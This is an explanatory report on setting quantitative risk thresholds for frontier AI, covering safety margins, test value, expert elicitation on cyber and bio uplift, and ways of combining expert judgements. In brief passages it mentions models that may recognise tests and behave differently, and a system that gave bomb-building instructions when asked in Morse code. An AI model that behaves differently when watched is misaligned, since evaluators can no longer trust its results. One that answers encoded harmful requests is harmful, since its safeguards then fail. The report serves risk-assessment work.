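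OpenAI's framework doesn't state how probable the company thinks severe harm would be just below a capability threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives OpenAI 16% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the company doesn't explicitly link its capability thresholds to its definition of severe harm. Koessler and colleagues say that ignoring likelihood can make capability thresholds too strict, for example when attackers have no access to the model.

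This reply shows that developers must judge how likely harm is, but not that experts can put a reliable number on it. Parents can decide that a pond needs a fence without estimating the probability that a child will drown. A developer can similarly judge that one model is more dangerous than another and set a threshold between them. If it then invents a probability to justify the threshold, people may trust the judgement more than they should.

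Stating the probability still makes the judgement easier to criticize. Suppose a company's cyber threshold implies a 1% yearly chance of 1,000 deaths, while its biology threshold implies a 0.001% yearly chance of the same toll. If both thresholds instead used phrases like "significantly help", readers would not see the inconsistency. A forum post by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, adds that probabilities let people track who makes accurate predictions about AI progress. Such tracking works for frequent events, such as new test results, but it would not show who overestimates rare catastrophes.

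The sceptical argument also gives developers no reason to leave safeguards off. If experts cannot reliably estimate a model's risk, a developer cannot use their estimates to show that the risk is below 1%. To justify leaving safeguards off, the developer would need other evidence that the model is safe, or a good argument that the safeguards are too burdensome to be worthwhile under such uncertainty.

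## When a margin and a full distribution give different answers

A developer that multiplies its best estimate by a safety factor will often reach the same decision as one that uses a full expert distribution. The two methods are most likely to give different answers when experts are very unsure, because the safety factor stays the same however wide the distribution is. The amount of uncertainty that a given factor covers is easy to calculate for a lognormal distribution.

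### The percentile a margin covers

Let m be the median of the distribution, which is the expert's best estimate, and let s be the standard deviation of the logarithm of the risk. For each expert on the panel, s is about 0.98. If the developer multiplies m by a factor k, the margin is large enough when the true risk, R, is at most k × m.

The logarithm of R follows a bell curve centred on ln(m). The logarithm of k × m is higher than this centre by ln(k), or ln(k)/s standard deviations. So the probability that the margin is large enough is:

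P(R ≤ k × m) = Φ(ln(k) / s)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. In these symbols, the earlier formula for the mean is m × exp(s²/2), where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The table shows what happens to a margin with a factor of 10 as the spread grows.

| s | 90% interval | Percentile covered by a factor of 10 | Mean | Factor needed to cover the 95th percentile |
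|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m/5.2 to 5.2m | about 99th | 1.65m | 5.2 |
| 1.4 | m/10 to 10m | 95th | 2.7m | 10 |
| 2.3 | m/44 to 44m | 84th | about 14m | 44 |
| 3 | m/139 to 139m | 78th | about 90m | 139 |

When s is 1, the factor-of-10 margin is more than enough. When s is 2.3, the true risk has a 16% chance of exceeding the margin. The mean is also above the margin, as it is whenever s exceeds about 2.15.

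This can change the decision. If the threshold is 1% and the best estimate is 0.09%, multiplying the estimate by a margin of 10 gives 0.9%, so the safeguards stay off. With s at 1, a developer using the full distribution would probably agree, since the mean is about 0.15% and the probability that the risk exceeds 1% is about 0.8%. With s at 2.3, the mean is about 1.3% and that probability is about 15%. The lognormal includes impossible yearly risks above 100%, but capping them at 100% only lowers the mean to about 1.1%. The developer using the full distribution would now want the safeguards on, while the one using the fixed margin would still leave them off, because the 0.9% figure doesn't depend on s.

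### When a fixed margin is enough

A fixed factor works well if the spread is known and stays about the same from case to case. The developer can then choose the factor that covers the percentile it wants, without working out a full distribution each time. A factor of 10 covers at least the 95th percentile if s is at most 1.4.

*Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* describes a proposal to treat the factor of 10 used in toxicology as the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution with a median of about 3. Under this proposal, a factor of 3 would be enough about half the time, and even a factor of 10 would be too small about one time in twenty.

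The protection also varies between chemicals. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* reports estimates of how many people would still react to a tenth of the dose that affects 5% of those exposed. The figure was no more than about 8 in 100,000 for half the chemicals in one database, and no more than 2 in 1,000, about 25 times as many, for 95% of them. A regulator that applied the same factor to all of them would unintentionally give people very different levels of protection.

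The spread of AI risk estimates is probably less stable than this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), plausible scenarios for 2030 range from a plateau near current abilities to dramatic acceleration, and test results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk. A new model could leave experts' best estimates unchanged but make them much less sure, perhaps because it can use tools that nobody has tested thoroughly. A safety factor chosen for earlier models would then cover a lower percentile of the experts' distribution.

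### Scaling the margin to the spread

The developer can avoid this problem by recalculating the factor whenever the spread changes. To cover the 95th percentile, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, it would use:

k = exp(1.645 × s)

In the example with a best estimate of 0.09%, the factor would be 5.2 when s is 1 and 44 when s is 2.3. The adjusted estimates would be about 0.5% and 4%, so the safeguards would be off in the first case and on in the second. An exceedance rule with a 5% limit would give the same decisions, because the two rules are now equivalent. To match the expected-harm rule instead, the developer would use a factor of exp(s²/2), which is 1.65 when s is 1 and 14 when s is 2.3.

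Some regulators already adjust their factors in a rougher way. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance for establishing and applying tolerable upper intake levels for vitamins* divides a dose taken from studies by an uncertainty factor that increases with the uncertainty. Chiu and Slob (2015) go further in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*. Under their method, a regulator chooses how severe an effect to prevent, what share of people may still suffer it and how confident it wants to be, then calculates the dose from a distribution. They also point out that if exposure exceeds a limit based on a fixed factor, regulators can say only that a risk "cannot be excluded", so they cannot weigh the cost of reducing exposure against the benefit.

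A scaled margin is reliable only if the estimate of s is accurate. If experts report a spread of 1 when 1.5 would be justified, the developer will use a factor of 5.2 and believe it covers the 95th percentile, but it will cover only about the 86th. A fixed factor of 10 would have covered the 94th. A developer that doubts its experts' intervals could therefore scale the margin but set a minimum factor.

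### What more testing is worth

When the two methods disagree, the developer can also try to reduce the uncertainty before deciding. Suppose a model's yearly risk of disaster is either 2%, with probability 0.3, or 0.2%, with probability 0.7. The disaster would do 1,000 units of harm. Safeguards cost 5 units a year and remove 80% of the risk.

| | Risk is 2% | Risk is 0.2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
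| Harm prevented | 16 | 1.6 | 5.92 |
| Cost of safeguards | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Net value of safeguards | 11 | −3.4 | 0.92 |

The safeguards are worth using if the risk is above 0.625%. A developer that tripled the more likely figure, 0.2%, as a safety margin would get 0.6% and leave them off. The mean risk is 0.74%, so a developer using the full distribution would switch them on and gain 0.92 units on average.

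A developer that knew the true risk would use safeguards only if the risk was 2%, and would gain 0.3 × 11 = 3.3 units on average, compared with 0.92 without knowing it. Knowing the risk is therefore worth 3.3 − 0.92 = 2.38 units, and no test can be worth more than that. All of this value comes from avoiding needless safeguards, because if the risk is 2%, the developer would have used safeguards anyway.

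Real tests are worth less because they make mistakes. If a test gave the right answer 80% of the time whichever risk was true, it would be worth about 1.24 units. A test that was right 55% of the time would be worth nothing, because the developer should keep the safeguards on regardless of the result.

### The cost of waiting

The figure of 2.38 assumes that the test results arrive immediately. If testing takes six months and the model is used without safeguards during that time, people are exposed to the full risk for half the year. If harm and costs are spread evenly over the year, the developer gains nothing in the first half and 1.65 units in the second, still more than the 0.92 it would gain by using safeguards all year without testing. But if the test takes longer than about eight and a half months, the developer would do better to skip it and use safeguards from the start.

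The developer can avoid most of this loss by using interim safeguards during the six months of testing. It then gains 0.46 units in the first half of the year and 1.65 in the second, or 2.11 in total.

Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of delay in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, using a hypothetical chemical to which 350 million people are exposed. In one scenario, a regulator that weighs costs against benefits would gain 11.6 billion dollars from learning immediately how toxic the chemical is. If the same perfect information took five years to arrive, waiting for it would leave the regulator about 2 billion dollars worse off than acting at once. A rough test that took one year was worth 7 billion dollars, while a more precise one that took five years had a negative value. These results depend on the assumption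 that the regulator does nothing to reduce exposure while it waits.

*A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* found that making a test five times faster could matter more than making it five times more precise. Precision mattered about as much as speed when regulators had to distinguish small differences in risk. An AI developer might therefore do better with a rough test before release than with a large uplift study that finishes after millions of people have used the model.

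Interim safeguards wouldn't be justified if the probability of the higher risk in the example were below about 24%, because on average they would cost more than the harm they prevented. The developer should then leave them off while it tested, but it might still use cheaper measures, such as monitoring or a limited release. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a regulator could set several risk thresholds, each with its own safeguards, which would allow such partial measures. A developer that planned to publish the model's weights would have to wait until it had the test results.

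### When an interval overlaps the threshold

When the confidence interval for a model's uplift overlaps the threshold, the larger study that Raman and colleagues call for may not be feasible. In the earlier example, where the threshold was 15 percentage points and the average uplift was 10, give or take 8, the developer would need about 2.6 times as many participants to bring the top of the interval below 15, assuming the average stayed the same. If the average had been 14, the developer would need 64 times as many, and few developers could run such a study.

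The developer should also combine the results of all its studies and say in advance how many participants it will recruit. Even if the true uplift is exactly at the threshold, a study has a 2.5% chance of producing a 95% interval that lies entirely below it. A developer that ran five separate studies and reported only the most favourable one would have about a 12% chance of getting such a result.

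A larger sample reduces only one kind of uncertainty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after its release. Thousands more trials in plain English would have narrowed the interval without revealing this flaw.

Hagiwara and colleagues also modelled a regulator that acts only when the 5th to 95th percentile range lies entirely above its target risk, and waits for more data when the range includes the target. In the scenario where the regulator was also uncertain about people's exposure to the chemical, it remained undecided about 85% of the time even with perfect knowledge of the chemical's toxicity. Similarly, an AI developer that waits for a clear answer may wait indefinitely if most of its uncertainty is about attackers and defences.

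The advice to collect more data is sensible, but it leaves open whether the safeguards should be on in the meantime. The regulator that Hagiwara and colleagues modelled leaves people exposed while it waits, whereas a developer applying the rule-out standard to the same evidence would keep the safeguards on.

### The incentive to stay uncertain

The example with risks of 2% and 0.2% also shows how much a developer's interest in testing can depend on where the burden of proof lies. Suppose the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm from a disaster. Safeguards would then never be worthwhile for the developer, because even at a 2% risk they would save it 1.6 units and cost it 5.

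If the rules let the developer leave safeguards off until a test shows that the risk is 2%, a perfect test would cost the developer about 1 unit on average, even if the test itself were free, because there is a 30% chance that the result would require it to pay for safeguards. If the safeguards must stay on until a test shows that the risk is only 0.2%, the same test is worth about 3.4 units to the developer, because there is a 70% chance that the result would allow it to remove them.

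Raman and colleagues suggest a version of the stricter rule in which regulators could bar models from sensitive uses, such as healthcare or lending, while risk estimates are very uncertain, even if they haven't reached a critical level. They also set their thresholds above the smallest detectable uplift so that developers have no reason to avoid sensitive tests.

However, putting the burden on developers gives them a reason to look for reassuring results. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several ways a company could do this, including putting little effort into capability elicitation, giving outside testers a weaker version of the model and not reporting important results. A scaled margin doesn't prevent this. If a developer runs many trials on a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, it may get a low estimate with a very narrow interval, and so a small margin. Raman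 and colleagues would give testers a version that doesn't require jailbreaking and let them train it further on specialist material. An outside auditor could check that the testers had done this before the developer was allowed to reduce its margin.

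## How evaluation results change expert estimates of risk

An auditor can check that testers brought out a model's full ability. But even a good test produces only a score, and most trigger rules need a probability of harm. To convert the score into that probability, a developer must judge what the model can do, how much that would help an attacker, how much more often attacks would succeed, and how much harm they would cause. Experts make most of these judgements, and each judgement adds uncertainty.

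### From a score to harm

A test score can understate or overstate a model's ability. It will be too low if capability elicitation is weak, for example because the testers gave the model poor tools or too few attempts. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Experts at the workshop the paper drew on also worried that models may recognize a test and behave differently. A score will be too high if the model saw the test questions in training. On a saturated benchmark, two models with the same score may still differ greatly in ability.

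Experts must then judge how much the ability would help someone. Most benchmarks pose separate, tidy problems, whereas an attacker faces many connected ones and may not know how to use the model well. Uplift studies measure this help directly, for example by having people attempt hands-on laboratory work with and without a model. But these studies are expensive, and their results apply only to the model tested, which a better one may soon replace.

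Help with a task must then change the outcome of an attack to increase risk. Suppose an attack requires five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, so about 3% of attempts succeed. A model that makes one step certain doubles this to about 6%. A model that raises every step to 75% increases it to about 24%, despite having a smaller effect on any single step. A developer that tests only one step could therefore think the first model is more dangerous.

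No benchmark measures how many people would attack, how often they would try, how much damage each successful attack would do or how defenders would respond.

### Updating on one test

Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model gives serious uplift. The developer runs a test that flags 80% of models that give serious uplift (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 30% of those that don't.

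Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would give serious uplift and the test would flag 160 of them. It would also flag 240 of the 800 others. If the test flags the developer's model, the probability of serious uplift is therefore:

160 / (160 + 240) = 40%

Of the models tested, 600 would test negative, including 40 that give serious uplift, so a negative result lowers the probability of serious uplift to about 7%. A developer whose limit is 10% would switch safeguards on after a positive result and leave them off after a negative one.

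Suppose weak capability elicitation reduces the sensitivity to 50%. The test then misses 100 of the 200 dangerous models, and a negative result leaves a probability of about 15% that the model is dangerous, so the safeguards should stay on. A negative result looks the same from either test, so the developer can't interpret it without knowing the sensitivity. Sensitivity is hard to measure because nobody has a large collection of models known to give serious uplift, so experts have to estimate it.

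The table adds a nearly saturated test, which flags 99% of dangerous models but also 90% of the others.

| Test | Probability after a positive result | Probability after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% sensitivity, 30% false positives | 40% | 7% |
| 50% sensitivity, 30% false positives | 29% | 15% |
| 99% sensitivity, 90% false positives | 22% | 2% |

A positive result on the nearly saturated test barely changes the original 20% estimate. A negative result would be very informative, but the developer would get one only about 8% of the time.

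A second test can help if it fails for different reasons than the first. If the test with 80% sensitivity and an independent test of the same quality both come back negative, the probability of serious uplift falls to 2%. If both tests use the same inadequate tools, the second negative result adds little information.

The update also changes the estimate of harm. Suppose the yearly risk of a disaster is 2% with serious uplift and 0.2% without it. The mean risk is 0.56% before the first test and 0.92% after a positive result. A developer comparing the mean with a 1% risk threshold would still leave the safeguards off. A developer using an exceedance rule with a 10% limit would switch them on, because the risk now has a 40% chance of exceeding 1%.

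### The Cybench pilot

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., 2025) asked cybersecurity experts to turn benchmark performance into probabilities. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, each listed with the fastest human team's solving time.

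The experts considered a scenario in which a criminal group attacks a large company. The group tricks an employee into giving it access, installs malware, then steals data or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the probability that the group would succeed in creating and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put this probability at 25% without AI. For a given exercise, the experts estimated what the probability would be if the group had full access to a model that could solve that exercise but nothing harder.

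Of 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers excluded two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The workshop lasted two hours and covered five exercises. For each one, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read about it and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes to revise their estimate.

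The appendix contains five complete sets of answers, three from Group A and two from Group B. The table gives the averages of their final estimates.

| Fastest human time on the hardest exercise solved | Group A | Group B | All five experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
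| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

The best models of the time could reliably solve exercises that took people up to about half an hour. Murray and colleagues concluded that such models raised the probability of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that models able to saturate Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. The experts disagreed more than the second range suggests. Their final estimates for the hardest exercise were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. The average, 58%, is far from every individual estimate.

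The groups disagreed about what the exercises show. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard problems would help them a lot. They also thought the harder exercises came close to real malware development. Group B replied that each exercise isolates one technical problem, while real malware development involves many at once. They also argued that few people know how to use a model effectively for such work.

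Discussion may have widened the gap between the two groups. On the first exercise, before any discussion, these five experts gave estimates between 25% and 35%. On the fourth, one member of Group A moved from 40% to 55% after talking to colleagues who had said 55% and 60%, while the two members of Group B, who had said 32% and 35%, both moved to 33%. The experts moved closer to others in their own group without hearing the other group's reasoning. Some disagreement probably existed from the start but didn't show because the first exercise was too easy, though the pilot can't show how much.

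The design had other weaknesses. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the exercises came in order of difficulty. Participants also made different assumptions about the company's defences and about whether the model could solve an exercise every time or only once. An exercise's difficulty was also an imperfect guide to danger. The third exercise took people about three times as long as the second, yet Group A's average estimate fell slightly. One member thought the third exercise was more tedious than creative, and that a model able to solve the second would be more useful to an attacker.

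The disagreement is large enough to change whether safeguards are triggered. Suppose the yearly probability of a disaster from such an attack is 0.5% without AI and rises in proportion to the success rate for malware. With a model that can solve the hardest exercise, Group A's average implies a risk of about 1.4%, and Group B's about 0.8%. A threshold of 1% would therefore trigger the safeguards under Group A's estimate but not under Group B's. Measuring the model's score more precisely would not help, because both groups already assumed the same score. The researchers reached a similar conclusion and recommended uplift studies rather than more hacking exercises.

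### SaferAI's six-step models

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, extended the idea from one step to whole attacks. The method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Combinations of attacker, target and type of cyberattack gave 560 possibilities, far too many to model, so the researchers kept the most plausible and representative ones.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. The probability of success has further parts, such as getting into the network and avoiding detection.
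3. Estimate each quantity without AI, using past incidents and expert review. To check that the review worked, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three.
4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how much AI could change each quantity.
5. Ask experts what each quantity would be for models at about five levels of ability. For every answer, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them.
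6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

For the simulation, analysts first turn each answer into a distribution. They use the Beta distribution for probabilities. Unlike the lognormal, it can't go above 100%, and it can lean heavily to either side. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use a related distribution called PERT, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is:

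(a + 4m + b) / 6

If an expert's distribution for the yearly number of attempts runs from 2 to 18 and peaks at 4, the mean is 6. As with the lognormal, the long upper tail raises the mean above the best guess of 4.

A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. One draw might have 40 attackers making 5 attempts each, with a 2% success rate and 1 million dollars of damage per success, for an expected 4 million dollars a year. The next might have 60 attackers, 8 attempts each, a 3% success rate and 2 million dollars of damage per success, for about 29 million. The computer repeats this many times, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation, and the results form a distribution of the expected yearly damage.

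Taking all the values in a draw from the same expert preserves the disagreement between experts. Someone who expects AI to help greatly with one step probably expects the same for others, and mixing their answers with a sceptic's would hide that pattern. But the computer draws each expert's values largely independently, so the method only partly accounts for the correlation between steps.

The distribution also describes average yearly damage, not the damage from individual attacks. An expected loss of 100 million dollars a year could come from thousands of small thefts or from a 1% annual chance of a 10-billion-dollar disaster. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates total damage when a few extreme events cause most of it, and they recommend modelling such events separately. These extreme events matter most for catastrophic-risk triggers.

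### Nine models of cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They used Cybench and BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software vulnerabilities. They compared a world without useful AI to two others, one where attackers have the best models of late 2025 and one where they have a model that saturates both benchmarks. In late 2025, the best models solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

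Human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. Each expert had to give about 50 sets of answers, and nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached agreed to take part. To cover the nine scenarios, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five fictional cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked these answers for implausible values.

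The models of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and saturating models raised it further. In the other two, the estimate fell at first, partly because the simulated experts expected current AI tools to hinder these attackers somewhat. The fall was also partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical intervals than the baseline, which removed part of the long upper tail and lowered the mean. A trigger based on the mean could therefore register a lower risk when only the way experts express uncertainty has changed.

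In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. These errors compound when the quantities are multiplied. If three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is too low by a factor of about 37. At the largest gap, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues consider it possible that the simulated experts underestimated risk throughout. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues also point out that developers would be using AI to judge the danger of AI, with few real outcomes to check its judgments against.

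The human estimates are not a reliable standard either. One expert gave a value a third of the figure for a world without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of ability. Experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the models became more capable. The resulting distribution was so skewed that its mean was above its 75th percentile. A developer that used the median would therefore estimate a much lower risk than one that used the mean.

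Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. The figures for the best models are also out of date. OpenAI has since judged that Astra can meet the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, so the estimates for a model that solves every task are probably the better guide to the most capable systems. But those estimates can't show how much more dangerous a model becomes beyond that point.

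### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, joined by arrows that show which influence others. Each of SaferAI's models is a simple Bayesian network that represents one type of attack. In their January 2026 paper, Jackson and colleagues propose broader networks that would include a model's abilities, who has access to it, how attackers behave and how well defences work. The final node would give a probability for each of several risk levels, such as "Low", "Medium", "High" or "Intolerable".

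In a small network invented for illustration, the success of a phishing message depends on its quality (ordinary or expert) and the target's filter (weak or strong).

| Message quality | Success with a weak filter | Success with a strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 1% |
| Expert | 20% | 4% |

Suppose half of targets have strong filters, and analysts think there is a 30% chance that a new model writes expert messages. The network then calculates a 5.7% chance that a message succeeds. If a test result raises the analysts' estimate from 30% to 80%, the chance of success rises to 10.2%. The network can also use an outcome to update the estimate of the model's ability. If analysts had no test result but learned that a message had succeeded, the probability that the model writes expert messages would rise from 30% to about 63%.

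Analysts can combine expert judgement with data by treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert expects 30% of attacks to succeed, and the analysts count this as 20 observations, 6 of them successes. If only 4 of the next 40 real attacks succeed, the estimate falls to 10 in 60, or about 17%. If the analysts had counted the expert's estimate as 200 observations, it would fall only to about 27%. The weight should reflect how much the expert knows, but in practice analysts have to judge that too.

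A realistic network needs many such judgements. A node that depends on five others, each with four possible states, has 1,024 combinations to fill in. Basic networks also can't represent feedback, such as defenders improving their filters after an attack and attackers adapting in turn. Analysts have to revise the structure regularly, and some of their data may come from security companies with an interest in exaggerating threats.

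Jackson and colleagues use phishing as an example of how to turn a qualitative threshold into measurable nodes, but don't propose a definitive threshold. They point to industries that have used Bayesian networks with little data, including shipping, where collisions are rare. They also accept that no network can determine which risks are intolerable, because that is a choice for society.

### Using the models in a trigger

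The pilot gives a probability for only one step, so a developer could not base a trigger on it alone. It is more useful for finding out what experts disagree about.

SaferAI's models come closer to what a decision rule needs, because they estimate harm in dollars. A developer could compare the mean with the cost of safeguards, as the expected-harm rule requires. It could also use the whole distribution for an exceedance rule. Murray and colleagues give the example of being 90% confident that a model with a certain score would cause expected yearly damage of more than $1 billion. The developer could work out in advance which scores would trigger safeguards, then apply the rule as soon as it tests a new model.

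A broad Bayesian network would suit an exceedance rule more directly. The developer could trigger safeguards whenever the probability of the "Intolerable" state exceeded its limit, and recalculate that probability when attackers or defences changed, even if the model's score stayed the same. But the result would depend heavily on where somebody drew the line between "High" and "Intolerable". With SaferAI's models, by contrast, a critic who disagreed about the threshold could apply a different one to the same distribution of damage.

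Both methods leave out some of the ways harm could happen, so they are better at justifying safeguards than at justifying their absence. If the total risk from nine scenarios already exceeds the threshold, adding a tenth can't lower it, but if the total falls short, the missing scenarios might push it over.

Nobody has validated either kind of model against actual catastrophes. Analysts can check whether small changes in the inputs reverse the decision, and can compare several models built on different assumptions. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants favoured using several models. If the same safeguard reduces risk most in all the models, a developer can choose it even when their estimates of total damage differ widely. A trigger depends on the total itself, so those estimates need to be closer together.

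The comparison with a world without AI will also become harder as attackers adopt AI, because new incident data will include attacks that used it in ways outsiders can't see.

### Estimates for biological attacks

Researchers have also made conditional estimates for biological attacks. Murray and colleagues describe one by Luca Righetti, who estimated how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would be if AI enabled another 10 in every 100 science and engineering undergraduates to produce a pathogen as complex as influenza.

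The Forecasting Research Institute asked conditional questions of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached a specified level of ability. On a question about mitigations, the median fell from 1.25% to 0.4%.

With a 1% threshold and no margin, safeguards would stay off if the experts' median estimate were 0.3% and be triggered if it were 1.5%. If the developer's safeguards could lower the risk all the way from 1.25% to 0.4%, they would remove 68% of it. In the earlier example of a disaster that does $10 billion of harm, they would prevent $85 million of expected harm a year and be worth their $50 million cost.

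However, as with the invented panel of five, the medians show little about how much the experts disagreed. A median of 1.5% means that at least half of the experts gave 1.5% or more, but some could have given far more. If a quarter of them had said 10%, the mean would be at least 2.9%, even if the lower half had all said 0%.

The median estimate of risk can rise fivefold even when most experts expect a much smaller increase. Suppose three experts put the risk at 0.1%, 0.3% and 2% without the new AI ability, and at 1.5%, 0.4% and 2.5% with it. The median rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, but two of the three experts expect an increase of about a third or less. A developer therefore needs both estimates from each expert to know how much a test result should change its own estimate of risk.

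## How the judgements of several experts are combined

Before a developer can apply most triggers, it has to combine its experts' answers into one, and its choice of formula can determine whether the safeguards are triggered. The panel's best estimates were 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.8% and 5%, and the risk threshold was 1%. The median gives 0.3%, the geometric mean of odds gives 0.48% and the arithmetic mean gives 1.28%, so only the arithmetic mean would trigger the safeguards. The experts' answers also depend on how the developer collects them, particularly on whether the experts talk to each other first.

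### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

*A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (Carvalho and Larson, 2012) distinguishes behavioural methods, in which experts share knowledge and ideally come to agree, from mathematical methods, which combine their separate answers using a formula. Three widely used protocols mix the two in different proportions.

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, the experts do not meet. Each expert first fills in a questionnaire privately. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, usually the median and the range that contains the middle half, along with the reasons people gave. The experts revise their answers, and those outside the range may have to explain why. The rounds continue until the answers change little between rounds. Traditional Delphi aims for consensus, and the result is usually the median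 of the last round.

The panel's first summary would show a median of 0.3%, with the middle half of the estimates between 0.2% and 0.8%. Expert E, who said 5%, might then lower that estimate because of a good argument or just to fit in, and the facilitator could not easily tell which.

A strict consensus rule can remove a minority view altogether. Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe a three-round method that the European Academy of Neurology used for Covid-19 when it had no solid evidence. Scientific panels wrote statements, and members who had not written them voted. Only statements with more than 70% agreement went on to the final round, in which the panels' co-chairs rated their importance. Under that rule, the statement "the risk is below 1%" would pass with four votes out of five, and a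 reader of the results might never learn about E.

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first research the question and privately give a range, a best guess and their confidence in the range, as SaferAI's experts did. They then see each other's answers without names and discuss the differences, to share evidence and check whether they understood the question in the same way. Afterwards each expert privately gives a second estimate, which doesn't have to agree with the others, and the facilitator combines these estimates with a formula, usually an average with equal weights.

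SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, starts in a similar way. The experts read a summary of the evidence, write down their percentiles privately, and then compare and discuss their distributions. Finally, the group has to agree on one distribution, which should represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The experts don't have to adopt it as their own opinion.

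Carvalho and Larson object that behavioural methods typically don't specify when experts can be expected to agree or when to stop. IDEA avoids this problem by stopping after the second estimate. It is also the better choice if disagreement should affect the trigger, because it keeps the five distributions separate to the end. SHELF suits a regulator that needs a single distribution with written reasons. With either method, all the experts should hear the same arguments, since the two discussion groups in the Cybench pilot diverged.

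### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

The developer could give more weight to experts who have shown they are good at expressing uncertainty. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, devised the best-known method for doing this. Analysts have used the university's software for weather forecasts, the risk that space debris poses to crewed spacecraft, and the future of polar bear populations.

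Alongside the real questions, the experts answer test questions, often called seed questions, whose answers only the analysts know. For each test question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. With 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should find about one true answer below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the 50th, nine between the 50th and the 95th, and one above the 95th. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, deviate from this pattern at least as much as the expert being scored. An expert whose true answers fall in the pattern 1, 9, 9, 1 scores 1. An overconfident expert with the pattern 4, 6, 6, 4 scores about 0.006.

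A second score rewards narrow intervals, because an expert could otherwise do well by giving intervals too wide to be useful. Cooke multiplies the two scores to get a weight, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The final distribution is a weighted average of the remaining experts' distributions.

Since calibration scores can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, one or two experts often get nearly all the weight. The panel's probability that the risk exceeds 1% would be about 3% if only A and B passed the cut-off with equal weights, and about 68% if only D and E did.

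Test questions should resemble the real one, which is difficult for AI because there have been too few AI-enabled attacks to ask about their death tolls. Analysts could instead ask about the results of unpublished uplift studies, the next model's benchmark scores or the number of cyber incidents in a recent quarter. But an expert who predicts benchmark scores well may have no idea how many groups would attempt a biological attack, and much of the panel's disagreement could be about that number. More generally, Carvalho and Larson caution that earlier successes are not necessarily a good guide to later ones.

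Experts can also be weighted without test questions, but those weights are harder to defend. In *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, Shaffer and Voicu (2026) illustrate their model of computer security with a survey of eight experts. They weight each expert's answers by the expert's own rating of their expertise. They concede that the arithmetic isn't valid, since someone who chooses 4 is not necessarily twice as expert as someone who chooses 2.

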